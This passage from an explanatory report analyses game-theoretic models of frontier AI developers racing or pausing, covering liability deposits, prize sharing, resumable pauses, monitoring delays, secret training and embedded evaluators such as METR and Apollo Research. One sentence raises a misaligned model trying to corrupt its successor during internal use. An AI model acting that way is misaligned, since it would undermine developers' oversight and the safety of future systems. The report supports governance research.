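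The table shows what each remedy would need to provide, on its own, to remove the advantage of leading in the example.

| Chance that the system is safe | Follower's share | Deposit lost if the system is unsafe | Deposit lost on any uncertified release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 4 | 2.0 |
| 81% | 40% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 41% | 44 | 4.4 |

Tan's main result on liability is that the deposit should be twice D, or 20 in the example. A deposit of that size would remove the motive to race until the combined expected payoff turned positive, at 81 per cent. Tan accepts that no company or country could set aside twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the rule more practical for severe disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still delay the race.

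The third column rises steeply because a developer with a safer system is less likely to lose its deposit. But in Tan's description of the remedy, unlike in the formula, a developer forfeits the deposit if it releases a system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system turns out to be safe. The last column applies that rule. The deposit then only has to match the advantage of leading, which is always less than the value of AGI. A developer might be able to afford this, but it would depend on a certifier who could judge safety well and withstand pressure to approve a release.

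Sharing the prize directly addresses the fear of coming second. Other research also offers some support for making the race less decisive. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

In the example, a follower's share of about 41 per cent would remove the motive to lead at any chance of safety up to 90 per cent. A share of only 33 per cent would delay the race until the chance reached 50 per cent, when release would still be far too dangerous. Too large a share can also cause problems, because the leader pays the cost of release. If the follower got half the prize, each developer would prefer the other to go first, and the race would become a war of attrition unless they shared the cost as well.

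The promise is hard to make believable because the leader would have little reason to pay once it had won, and the follower might be unable to force payment from a company that controlled such a powerful technology. The promise would be more credible if the follower already owned part of the leader or could soon sell a similar system of its own.

Rivals could also exchange benefits before anyone wins. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, so neither side has to rely on the winner's generosity after the race. But when the rewards of technological leadership are high, the pact works only for certain sizes of gap between the two states. A leading AI developer would also have to find discoveries that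 were valuable enough to persuade its rival to hold back but would not help the rival build the system they had agreed to delay.

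## Pauses that can be ended and answered

In Tan's model, the first release ends the game, but few steps in AI development are that final. A developer that trains a better model still has rivals, and a rival that has paused can start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed. A firm that has paused can resume at any time.

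Each firm's capability rises by one unit for each unit of time it spends at full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may occur at any time. Pausing does not remove this danger until the threshold catches up, because the danger comes from what the firm has already built. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the danger comes only from advancing further.

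Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing at speed g, in step with the threshold. Besides g, the outcome depends on four rates:

- a is how fast a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit;
- c is how fast its rival's full-speed progress lowers that profit, and is less than a;
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits;
- h is the risk of disaster per unit of time above the threshold.

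Fudenberg and Koh also let the risk grow with the distance above the threshold, but a constant risk makes the main results easier to follow.

### What restraint costs

A firm that paces instead of racing gives up (1 − g)a of profit growth. If its rival paces too, it gets (1 − g)c of that back. Restraint therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(a − c), and in return both avoid the risk h. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

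pacing together: P = 1 / [r − g(a − c)]

racing together: R = 1 / [r − (a − c) + h]

P is at least as large as R when h is at least (1 − g)(a − c), which is the lower cutoff.

Suppose now that the rival will race whatever happens. A firm that is level or behind cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the more advanced firm. A leader can reduce it, but gets nothing back from its rival and bears the whole loss of (1 − g)a. It will slow down only if h is greater than (1 − g)a, the upper cutoff.

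In one of their examples, Fudenberg and Koh set a at 2, c at 1, r at 3 and g at 0.5. If we take the unit of time to be ten years, a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit by 20 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 10 per cent, and firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, or 5 and 10 per cent a year. If the risk is 0.9, or 9 per cent a year, pacing is worth 0.40 (four years of current profit) and racing is worth 0.345 (about three and a half years).

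Below the lower cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. A firm can always secure R by racing, since its rival cannot overtake it and can only help it by going slower. Fudenberg and Koh prove that both firms race forever in every equilibrium if they also discount the future heavily enough. In the example, this would require r + h to exceed 5. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not, because a firm in the lead would do better to slow down.

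A risk of 0.9 is between the cutoffs, so the firms may race even though both would prefer to pace. Suppose one firm is on the threshold and has a lead of 0.1, equal to a year of full-speed progress. If it paces, its rival catches up in two years. If both then pace, the leader gets 0.370, more than the 0.345 from racing at once. If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader gets only 0.340. Whether the leader is better off pacing now therefore depends on what the rival does two years later.

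### The threat to race forever

Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can sustain permanent pacing between the cutoffs. Both firms pace, and if either ever stops, both race forever. A firm that stops pacing then gets 0.345 instead of 0.40.

The threat is credible in the sense that racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that will never stop. If a firm held back by one unit of capability, its later profits would be lower by a factor of e^a, or 7.4, while its chance of surviving to earn them would rise by a factor of at most e^(h/(1 − g)), or 6.0. Holding back therefore doesn't benefit the firm as long as h is at most (1 − g)a. Above that cutoff the threat isn't credible, but the firm would rather pace even if its rival could never retaliate.

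Still, two companies seem unlikely to race towards disaster for ever because one of them once trained a model too early. Both would be better off if they apologised, waited for safety to catch up and started again. If a firm considering breaking away expects this, the threat of an endless race does much less to deter it.

In an equilibrium, each player's reply is the best one available, but some economists require more. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, consider only equilibria in which partners never play a one-shot equilibrium that is worse for both than another one. Their test takes later play as given, so firms that both expected an endless race could pass it by racing today. It doesn't address the harder question of whether firms could agree to change what they expect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models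 whether countries would join an agreement to restrain AI, comply with it and restart development, also leaves renegotiation unsolved.

### Matching instead of punishing

Fudenberg and Koh describe a second way to sustain pacing that doesn't require anyone to carry out a mutually harmful threat. A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it has caught up. Firms that are level and slightly above the threshold both pause until safety reaches them, and then they pace. This works at any risk above the lower cutoff.

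A firm that breaks away from a tie gains nothing, because its rival speeds up at once to match it. Both are then above the threshold and exposed to danger, and neither has a lead. Matching also benefits the rival, because it recovers lost profit without adding to the danger, which the leader's position has already determined. Once the firms are level, they go back to waiting. This is a much more plausible account than an endless race of how a real pause might survive a violation.

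It does require a leader to let its rival catch up. In the example, a leader on the threshold will do so if its lead is less than about 2.9 years of full-speed progress. With a larger lead, it prefers to race forever, because it would have to hold back for too long before the firms could pace together. If the risk were above the upper cutoff, it would let the rival catch up however large the lead was. A leader already above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses, but only if risk grows with distance.

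The assumption that a follower can always keep up may be too optimistic. The model gives both firms the same top speed however far ahead one of them is, so it excludes a leader that uses its AI to accelerate its own research. Growth in computing power also makes it harder to respond in time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer's computing power quadruples in a year whether or not it uses that power for research, and that this doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. A developer that ended a year-long pause could then open up a given lead in half the time it would have taken before the pause. Its rival's computing power would have grown too, but the rival would have half as long to notice and respond.

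### What the ability to resume contributes

The example can also show how much of the stability comes from the rival's ability to answer. Suppose one firm had bound itself to pace forever, whatever the other did. The other could race ahead while its rival advanced at half speed, and this would be worth

1 / (r − a + cg + h) = 1 / 2.4 = 0.417

That is more than the 0.40 from pacing together, so the firm would break away. In the central test, the net gain from pacing together is 0.055, which is less than the first-mover gain of 0.072. When the rival can respond at once, the first-mover gain falls to zero, because a firm that breaks away gets the same 0.345 it would get if both had started racing together. A rival that notices late falls between these two cases, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain.

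If its rival could never respond, a firm would break the pause whenever h is below (1 − g)a, which is the upper cutoff again. So at every level of risk between the cutoffs, the pause holds only because each firm could restart if the other did. The rival's ability to restart, which was raised at the start as a worry, does mean that nobody can be certain the pause will last. But a company that dismantled its research programme to prove its sincerity might remove the only thing keeping its competitor waiting.

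In Gan's model, developers race even though they would gain greatly from slowing down together, because none of them can make its own restraint conditional on the others'. Each of three developers chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps to that share. In the baseline race, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists, with an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The shared pace that would maximise the developers' joint payoff takes 69 months and reduces that chance to about 4 per cent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. These figures come from a scenario, not from data.

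This flexibility has nothing to do with information, because everyone in Fudenberg and Koh's model knows from the start where the threshold is, how fast it moves and how dangerous it is to be above it. The waiting value is therefore zero, and all the gain from pacing comes from avoided risk. So the model gives good support to the claim that a resumable pause can be stable, but none to the claim that the value of learning makes it stable.

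The firms' interest in cooperating also differs somewhat from an interest in safety. When r + h is less than a, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but the racing exposes them to disaster. This cannot happen in the example, where r + h is 3.9 and a is 2, but more patient firms could cooperate this way. The model also counts only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

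### Faster safety progress, and starting in time

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that keeps pace with the threshold gives up less growth when the threshold moves quickly. The risk is 0.9 throughout the table, so racing is always worth 0.345.

| Safety speed g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.339 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
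| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.370 | Either |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.400 | Either |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.417 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

This is the opposite of Tan's result, in which the prospect of safer systems made developers start racing. Here a developer that falls behind can catch up, so it loses little by waiting when the prospects for safety are good.

The effect of faster safety progress depends on how risk changes beyond the threshold. If the risk is constant, a firm barely above the threshold faces all of it. If risk instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, a race that only just outpaces safety is only slightly dangerous. Under that second assumption, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With the example's other values and g at 0.5, racing is ruled out once each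 year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds about 7.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. As g approaches 1, this cutoff falls only to 4 points.

Patience helps too, but only if the risk rises as the race goes on. A patient firm then gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. Suppose each year's progress beyond the threshold adds 6.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. For a firm that discounts at 30 per cent a year, the race is as bad as one with a constant yearly risk of 9 per cent, and racing can be an equilibrium. For a firm that discounts at 20 per cent, the equivalent constant risk is 11.2 per cent, which is above the upper cutoff. Patience had the opposite effect in the safety-test model of Choi and colleagues.

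A pause also has to begin before the developers get too far ahead of safety. In the constant-risk example, two level firms will wait for safety to catch up only if it takes no more than about 15 months. If it would take longer, each firm would have to forgo growth for a long time while still exposed to the danger, so both prefer to keep racing even if they trust each other completely. At a risk of 15 per cent a year, they would wait for up to about 27 months. Society would presumably want them to wait much longer.

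Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as fixed, but developers could change it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that safety research runs at about 2.2 times its usual speed if a paused developer moves its capability research chips into safety work, and at half speed if all the chips go to serving customers. Gan measures safety differently, so these figures can't be used directly in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Still, if pausing developers used their idle chips for safety research, the pause would tend to become more stable as well as more useful. A pause could instead become less stable and less useful if safety researchers need more capable models to make progress, because holding back capability would then slow safety progress too.

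### When nobody knows how fast safety will improve

No one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Gan works out what this uncertainty means for a regulator that promises to limit monthly risk and to keep delay within 12 months, the time a foreign rival might need to catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without any safety research. Halving the risk takes 2.9 months with every chip devoted to safety, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises. A plan that begins with a year of pure safety research needs at least 69 per cent of the assumed productivity.

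This uncertainty makes learning valuable again. Suppose the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's example do not know whether g is 0.5 or zero. If it is zero, safety research achieves nothing and pacing means standing still forever, which is worth 0.333. Developers that had to commit permanently would choose pacing over racing only if they thought the chance that g was 0.5 was at least 17 per cent. If they could pause for six months, find out and then decide, a 3 per cent chance would be enough, because they would lose very little if safety research failed and keep the whole benefit if it worked.

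The option to stop waiting therefore makes developers much more willing to start, but it also means that the pause ends if the news is bad. With a risk of 0.9, pacing stops being an equilibrium when g is below 0.1, so developers that learned that safety research was barely working would start racing just when their systems were least likely to become safe. This is rational for the firms, which would otherwise give up profit for protection that never came. It is a poor outcome for everybody else, and a reason to want some limit on racing that does not depend on the firms' own calculations. Disagreement could end the pause sooner. If only one developer still had high hopes for safety research, its rival would leave and the first would have to follow.

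Uncertainty about where the threshold is may do more damage than uncertainty about its speed. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) finds that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a climate catastrophe if they know what level of emissions would trigger it and the benefits of avoiding it are high enough compared with the costs. This holds even if they don't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but coordination typically collapses if they don't know where the trigger lies. The same could easily happen with AI. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both see the line they have agreed not to cross, whereas real developers would have to argue about where it was. Each small advance would then add only a little to the expected danger, as it does when risk starts at zero and rises steadily. A developer could always claim that it had not yet gone too far.

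## Seeing whether a rival has stopped, and trusting that it will

A firm can respond to a rival's move only after noticing it. In the model of resumable pauses, each firm could see the other's capability at every moment. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh start with the same assumption. They then add a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and after that they let each firm doubt that its rival would ever stop.

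The two firms advance at the same speed, each until it stops for good. Progress affects profits as it did in the pacing model, but here both firms remain in danger until both have stopped, and then the danger disappears.

### How far the race goes when both firms can see

At every moment, a firm compares the rate at which further progress would raise its profit with the rate at which disaster might strike, and it wants to stop once the risk is at least as large as the gain. This comparison gives a lower and an upper bound on how far the technology advances.

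The floor is the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never got started, would stop. The ceiling is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it kept wrongly assuming that the rival was about to stop. That assumption makes further progress look more profitable than it is, so the firm stops late.

Neither of the two firms, A and B, passes the ceiling. If A stops there, further progress isn't worth the risk for B, so B stops too and the danger ends. If A carried on, it would do worse than by stopping even if B stood still, and even worse if B advanced too.

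The floor holds because the last firm to stop faces a rival that has made some progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

In one example, the firms compete for a market, and the more advanced firm has the larger share. With one set of values, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 plus its rival's market share, and the risk at technology level t is 0.2 × e^(0.4t). Two equally advanced firms each have half the market, so the rate is 0.8 for both. The risk reaches 0.8 at a technology level of 3.47, which is the ceiling. A monopolist would stop at 1.91 because it has fewer customers left to win.

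The chance of disaster is 44 per cent before the technology reaches the floor and 78 per cent before it reaches the ceiling. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms continue to the ceiling. If the firms always split the market equally, whoever was ahead, they would stop at a level of 1.01, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Perfect monitoring therefore limits how far the firms race, but reaching that limit can still be very dangerous.

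### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. A firm may therefore prefer to keep racing, even though it would stop if its rival could see it do so immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant risk that is already high enough for both firms to want to stop together. In the symbols of the pacing model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a = 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at rate c = 0.25, the discount rate is r = 0.1 and the risk is h = 1. If these are yearly rates, a continuing race would end in disaster after one year on average. Measured in years of current profit, a firm gets

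- 10 if both stop now;
- 1.18 if both race forever;
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

If news takes T years on average, stopping first is worth

0.74 + 9.26 / (1 + 1.35T)

This equals the value of racing forever when T is 15. In general, racing forever can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than (h − a + c) / (r × a).

The limit of fifteen years is so long that a delay in seeing whether a rival has stopped would hardly be enough on its own to keep these two firms racing. But it is that long because the firms are patient and the danger is extreme. If the risk were 0.6 and the discount rate 0.3, the limit would be 28 months. Greater danger makes a longer delay tolerable because it reduces the value of an endless race by more than it reduces the value of stopping.

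The delay is the time it takes to prove that a developer has stopped. A developer can announce a stop today, but its rival may need months to rule out secret work. A developer that wants its rival to stop too therefore has a reason to make itself easy to inspect.

Faster news rules out the endless race, but each firm would still rather stop second. If news takes a month on average, a firm that stops first gets 9.06, and a firm that races on until it learns of the stop gets 9.60. The result is a short war of attrition. Racing together for another month lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.60, so neither will hold out for long to gain 0.54. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the technology passes the ceiling on average by at most a multiple of the delay.

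### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

In those calculations, each firm was certain that its rival would stop after seeing it stop. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a "crazy" rival that never stops, which could simply be a developer convinced that its technology is harmless.

Firms can stop together on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. The table shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is willing to stop, using the original values (h = 1 and r = 0.1).

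| Average delay | Every equilibrium is an endless race | Racing and stopping are both equilibria | Stopping first beats an endless race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 1 year | Below 11% | Never | Above 11% |
| 6 months | Below 8% | Never | Above 8% |

With low trust, nobody stops and disaster is certain. With medium trust, the firms can stop together on a date they both expect, but neither would stop first, so they may also race forever. With high trust, a firm would rather stop first than race forever.

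As the delay gets shorter, the trust needed to avoid an endless race first rises and then falls. Suppose each firm thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop. The next table gives the value of each course of action.

| | Delay of 4 years | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the expected date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
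| Stop first | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs four years to see that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so the firms can stop together on the expected date. With a delay of one year, each firm would rather let the date pass and check that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, because the rival would learn of it too slowly. With a delay of six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would follow soon enough.

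At this level of trust, an early stop is possible if the delay is longer than about 27 months or shorter than about seven, but not in between. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore rule out an early stop by shortening the delay into that range. This danger is greatest for firms that barely trust each other, since in this example a firm that put the chance at 20 per cent would never be in the low-trust zone.

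Even if firms learn quickly whether a rival has stopped, they have only a weak guarantee against an endless race when trust is low. Fudenberg and Koh show that when trust is high enough, the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the odds needed to the actual odds. If news takes six months to arrive and each firm sees a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing, that limit is about 90 per cent. If each firm saw a one in two chance, the limit would be below 1 per cent.

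The trust required is very low in this example because racing is nearly suicidal. With the milder risk of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, every equilibrium is an endless race unless a firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is above 58 per cent when news of the rival's conduct takes a year to arrive, or above 35 per cent when it takes three months. Even with instant news, the chance would have to be above 27 per cent. Better monitoring can reduce the trust that firms need but can't replace it, because knowing what a rival is doing doesn't make an unwilling rival stop.

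### Secret progress during a pause

Stopping is final in *Racing to Ruin*, so a firm has to confirm only once that its rival has stopped. If firms can restart, each has to keep checking. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version in which Fudenberg and Koh add a disclosure lag, so a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys the new model and its rival sees it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh cite Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011) as earlier work on preemption when firms observe their progress privately.

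Suppose both firms have agreed to pace themselves, and one secretly goes to full speed. Its rival doesn't notice until the first model developed at full speed comes out. The rival then speeds up too, but its own faster work takes just as long to reach the market. By then, the firm that broke the agreement has a lead, which it keeps because both firms now advance at the same speed.

In the earlier pacing example (a = 2, c = 1, r = 3, a safety speed of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9), pacing together was worth 0.40. Breaking away was worth 0.345 if the rival responded at once and 0.417 if it never responded. With a disclosure lag of L, breaking away is worth

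0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

This reaches 0.40 when the lag L is about 0.61 time units in the model, and pacing can last if the lag is no longer than that. The next table gives the longest workable lag at other levels of risk.

| Risk | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

At or above a risk of 1.0, the upper cutoff for pacing, a firm would keep to the safe pace even if its rival raced, so secrecy no longer matters. Near the lower cutoff of 0.5, a firm gains so little from the pause that even brief secrecy would tempt it to race. Faster safety progress also makes secrecy less harmful. At a risk of 0.9, the pause holds with a lag of at most 0.12 if the safety speed is 0.3, and with any lag if the safety speed is 0.6.

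None of these figures is an estimate in months or years. If one time unit is ten years, as in the earlier reading, the limit of 0.61 is about six years, but nobody has measured the rates behind it. If profits, risk and safety research all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about seven months.

The model may also understate the harm from secrecy, for two reasons. First, its firms respond to a violation by racing forever, but a milder and more believable response would probably deter less. Second, a hidden AI system in the model does nothing until its release, but a developer that used the system for research would have a larger lead by the time its rival found out.

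An unreleased model can also be dangerous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. So rivals who verify a pause only by watching each other's releases could miss both a secret lead and a danger they all share.

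### What rivals could learn about each other in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh included the lag because of a real gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. To support this, they cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

A rival that judged Anthropic by its public releases could have been late to notice that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones) reports the results of a later METR study of the company. The study's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. On thezvi's reading, somebody who looked only at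 public models could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one sudden jump, but the internal models made that argument untenable.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor who works inside the company, could shorten or remove the lag. In September 2026, Anthropic promised such evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, the two companies had taken quite different approaches.

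Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

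In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is much narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms under which METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

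Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. As thezvi notes, Transluce will not be able to publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones a worried rival would most want to know about.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found that the programme offers much more restricted access than Altman had promised. According to thezvi, three former OpenAI safety researchers called it a retreat from his pledge. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, so they are not neutral, but the programme's terms support their complaint. The programme is a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce say they plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

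Even Anthropic's arrangement serves a different purpose from the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. METR assesses whether Anthropic's models and practices are dangerous, whereas a rival in a joint pause would want to know quickly whether Anthropic had sped up. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access partly because it cannot publish commercially sensitive facts, including details of its computing power and training. METR's study shows that an evaluator can publish an estimate of a company's pace, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow it down, which would have helped a rival predict its pace.

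An evaluator could solve much of this problem by answering one narrow question, such as whether the company has trained anything above an agreed limit since the last report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. A company's claim that it is keeping a pause would fit that design, and the evaluator could report yes or no without revealing how the company trains its models. The reports would have to be frequent, because with yearly reports a breach could go undisclosed for up to a year.

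Embedded evaluators may be more useful for keeping a pause than for starting one. In the disclosure-lag model, a shorter lag always makes pacing easier to sustain, because developers can respond to a violation sooner. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, a shorter delay can also encourage each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Developers that barely trust each other might therefore do better to have fast-reporting evaluators in place before they set a date to stop.

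### What computing power can reveal

Rivals could also monitor each other's computing power. Large training runs need data centres with many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, all of which is hard to hide. By counting a developer's chips, rivals can work out the most it could train in a given time. If that limit is low enough, they can rule out a much larger model without relying on the developer's word.

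Frontier developers, however, already have enough chips for large training runs, so rivals would need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre can use about as much power when it serves customers as when it trains a model. A developer that paused training and moved its chips to safety research, as Gan's model suggests it might, could look from outside as though it had never paused. Records of which jobs ran on which chips would show more, but checking them would require access to the company's systems.

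Measuring compute also shows little about whether a developer's methods have improved. If researchers found a way to get the same capability from half the computing power, a developer could advance while staying below a limit on compute. Monitoring chips would therefore be a better way to verify a pause in very large training runs than a pause in capability gains.

A monitor that can't distinguish training from other work will also raise false alarms. Suppose a rival trains in secret in 10 per cent of months. The monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those months, but also in 30 per cent of the months when the rival keeps its word. Only one alarm in four is then correct. If the developers had threatened to race forever after any violation, they would probably end the pause over a false alarm. The matching strategy is much safer because they could return to the pause after a mistake. Even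 so, it would be better to send an evaluator to check before responding.

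## More than two developers, and those who do not join

Each extra developer in a joint pause is one more that the others have to watch and trust. In the first stag hunt, a developer had to be at least 75 per cent sure that its only rival would wait. If the payoffs stay the same, a single early move ends the pause for everybody, and rivals decide independently, a developer with four rivals has to be about 93 per cent sure that each one will wait. With nine rivals, the figure is about 97 per cent. The requirement is less strict if the rivals respond to the same evidence, since they will then tend to wait or move together.

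A larger number of rivals can also reduce what each developer gains by waiting.

### How the premium for waiting shrinks

The best-known result on this is in *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002), which concludes that competition drastically reduces the value of waiting, so firms invest almost as soon as they expect to break even. In the model, firms sell the same product, demand changes randomly, and each firm can add a little capacity at any time. New capacity lowers the price of everything already on sale. A firm with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth of that loss, so it has less reason to wait than a firm without rivals, which bears all of it.

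The formula is simplest in the notation of Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*. Let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. A firm with market share s builds when the price reaches the level at which perfectly competitive firms would build, divided by 1 − s/e. With n equal firms, s is 1/n, so the expected profit on new capacity, as a share of its cost, is

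1 / (n × e − 1)

The table applies this to an elasticity of 1.5, a 4 per cent interest rate, 20 per cent volatility and no expected growth in demand.

| Number of firms | Expected profit on new capacity, as a share of cost | Yearly revenue per $1 of capacity when firms build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 24 cents |
| 2 | 50% | 12 cents |
| 5 | 15% | 9.2 cents |
| 10 | 7% | 8.6 cents |
| Very many | 0% | 8 cents |

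The first few rivals account for most of the fall. Even in the last row, firms wait until revenue is twice the interest cost, although the delay earns them no profit. They wait because their rivals' building caps the price, but nothing stops it from falling. Greater uncertainty would raise every figure in the last column but would not change the profit shares, which depend only on the number of firms and the elasticity.

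In AI, this fits building data centres to serve customers more closely than training a new frontier model, which a developer can't do in tiny steps. The firms in Grenadier's model are also learning about demand, not safety.

### What happens when firms can react

Grenadier's firms respond to changes in demand but not to each other's investments. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, point out that the equilibrium fails once firms can respond to each other. If two firms both plan to build at 12 cents, either could build slightly earlier and take the growth that its rival was waiting for. Back and Paulsen find an equilibrium in which firms keep moving earlier until waiting has no value. In the table, two firms would then build at 8 cents, as a very large number of firms would.

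That is not the only possible outcome. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, shows that two firms can keep some of the value of waiting if their plans depend on how much capacity each already has. In his equilibrium, the price at which both firms build is

the competitive price + c / (capacity of the larger firm)

where c measures how patient the firms are. A firm that builds more than planned becomes the larger one, which lowers the price at which both will build in future. Its rival therefore expands sooner, and the early investment doesn't pay. Nobody has to remember past violations or threaten an endless race.

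With the table's values, firms in the most patient version of this equilibrium first build at a price of 12 cents, the same as Grenadier's figure for two firms. But that price falls to 10 cents once both firms have doubled in size, so the value of waiting shrinks as the industry grows.

Novy-Marx also finds an equilibrium in which firms react to each other and reproduce Grenadier's outcome. In another, two firms share the monopoly profit, which in the table means waiting until 24 cents. This sharing requires each firm to respond instantly to any deviation, and Novy-Marx warns that it depends critically on the firms having perfect information about each other.

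Two firms could therefore build at anything from 8 to 24 cents. Going from two firms to ten in Grenadier's model lowers the figure by only 3.4 cents, so how quickly rivals can see and respond to each other may matter more than their number. In practice the two are connected, because ten developers are harder to watch than two.

### Why differences preserve delay

Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, rejects Grenadier's conclusion for industries where firms differ and new investment damages their existing business. He finds that these firms pass up some profitable projects and that their options to wait remain valuable despite competition.

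In a 2003 draft, Novy-Marx explains why with an example from property. The owner of an empty city lot and the owner of a 15-storey apartment block next door could both put up an office tower. The second owner would have to demolish a building that earns rent, so for now she isn't really competing for the project. She might compete later, if the city grew enough to justify a 60-storey tower. Novy-Marx makes the same point about jumbo jets. Boeing was already selling its 747, so it had much more to lose than Airbus did from launching a new one. In this model, firms still delay even when there are infinitely many of them.

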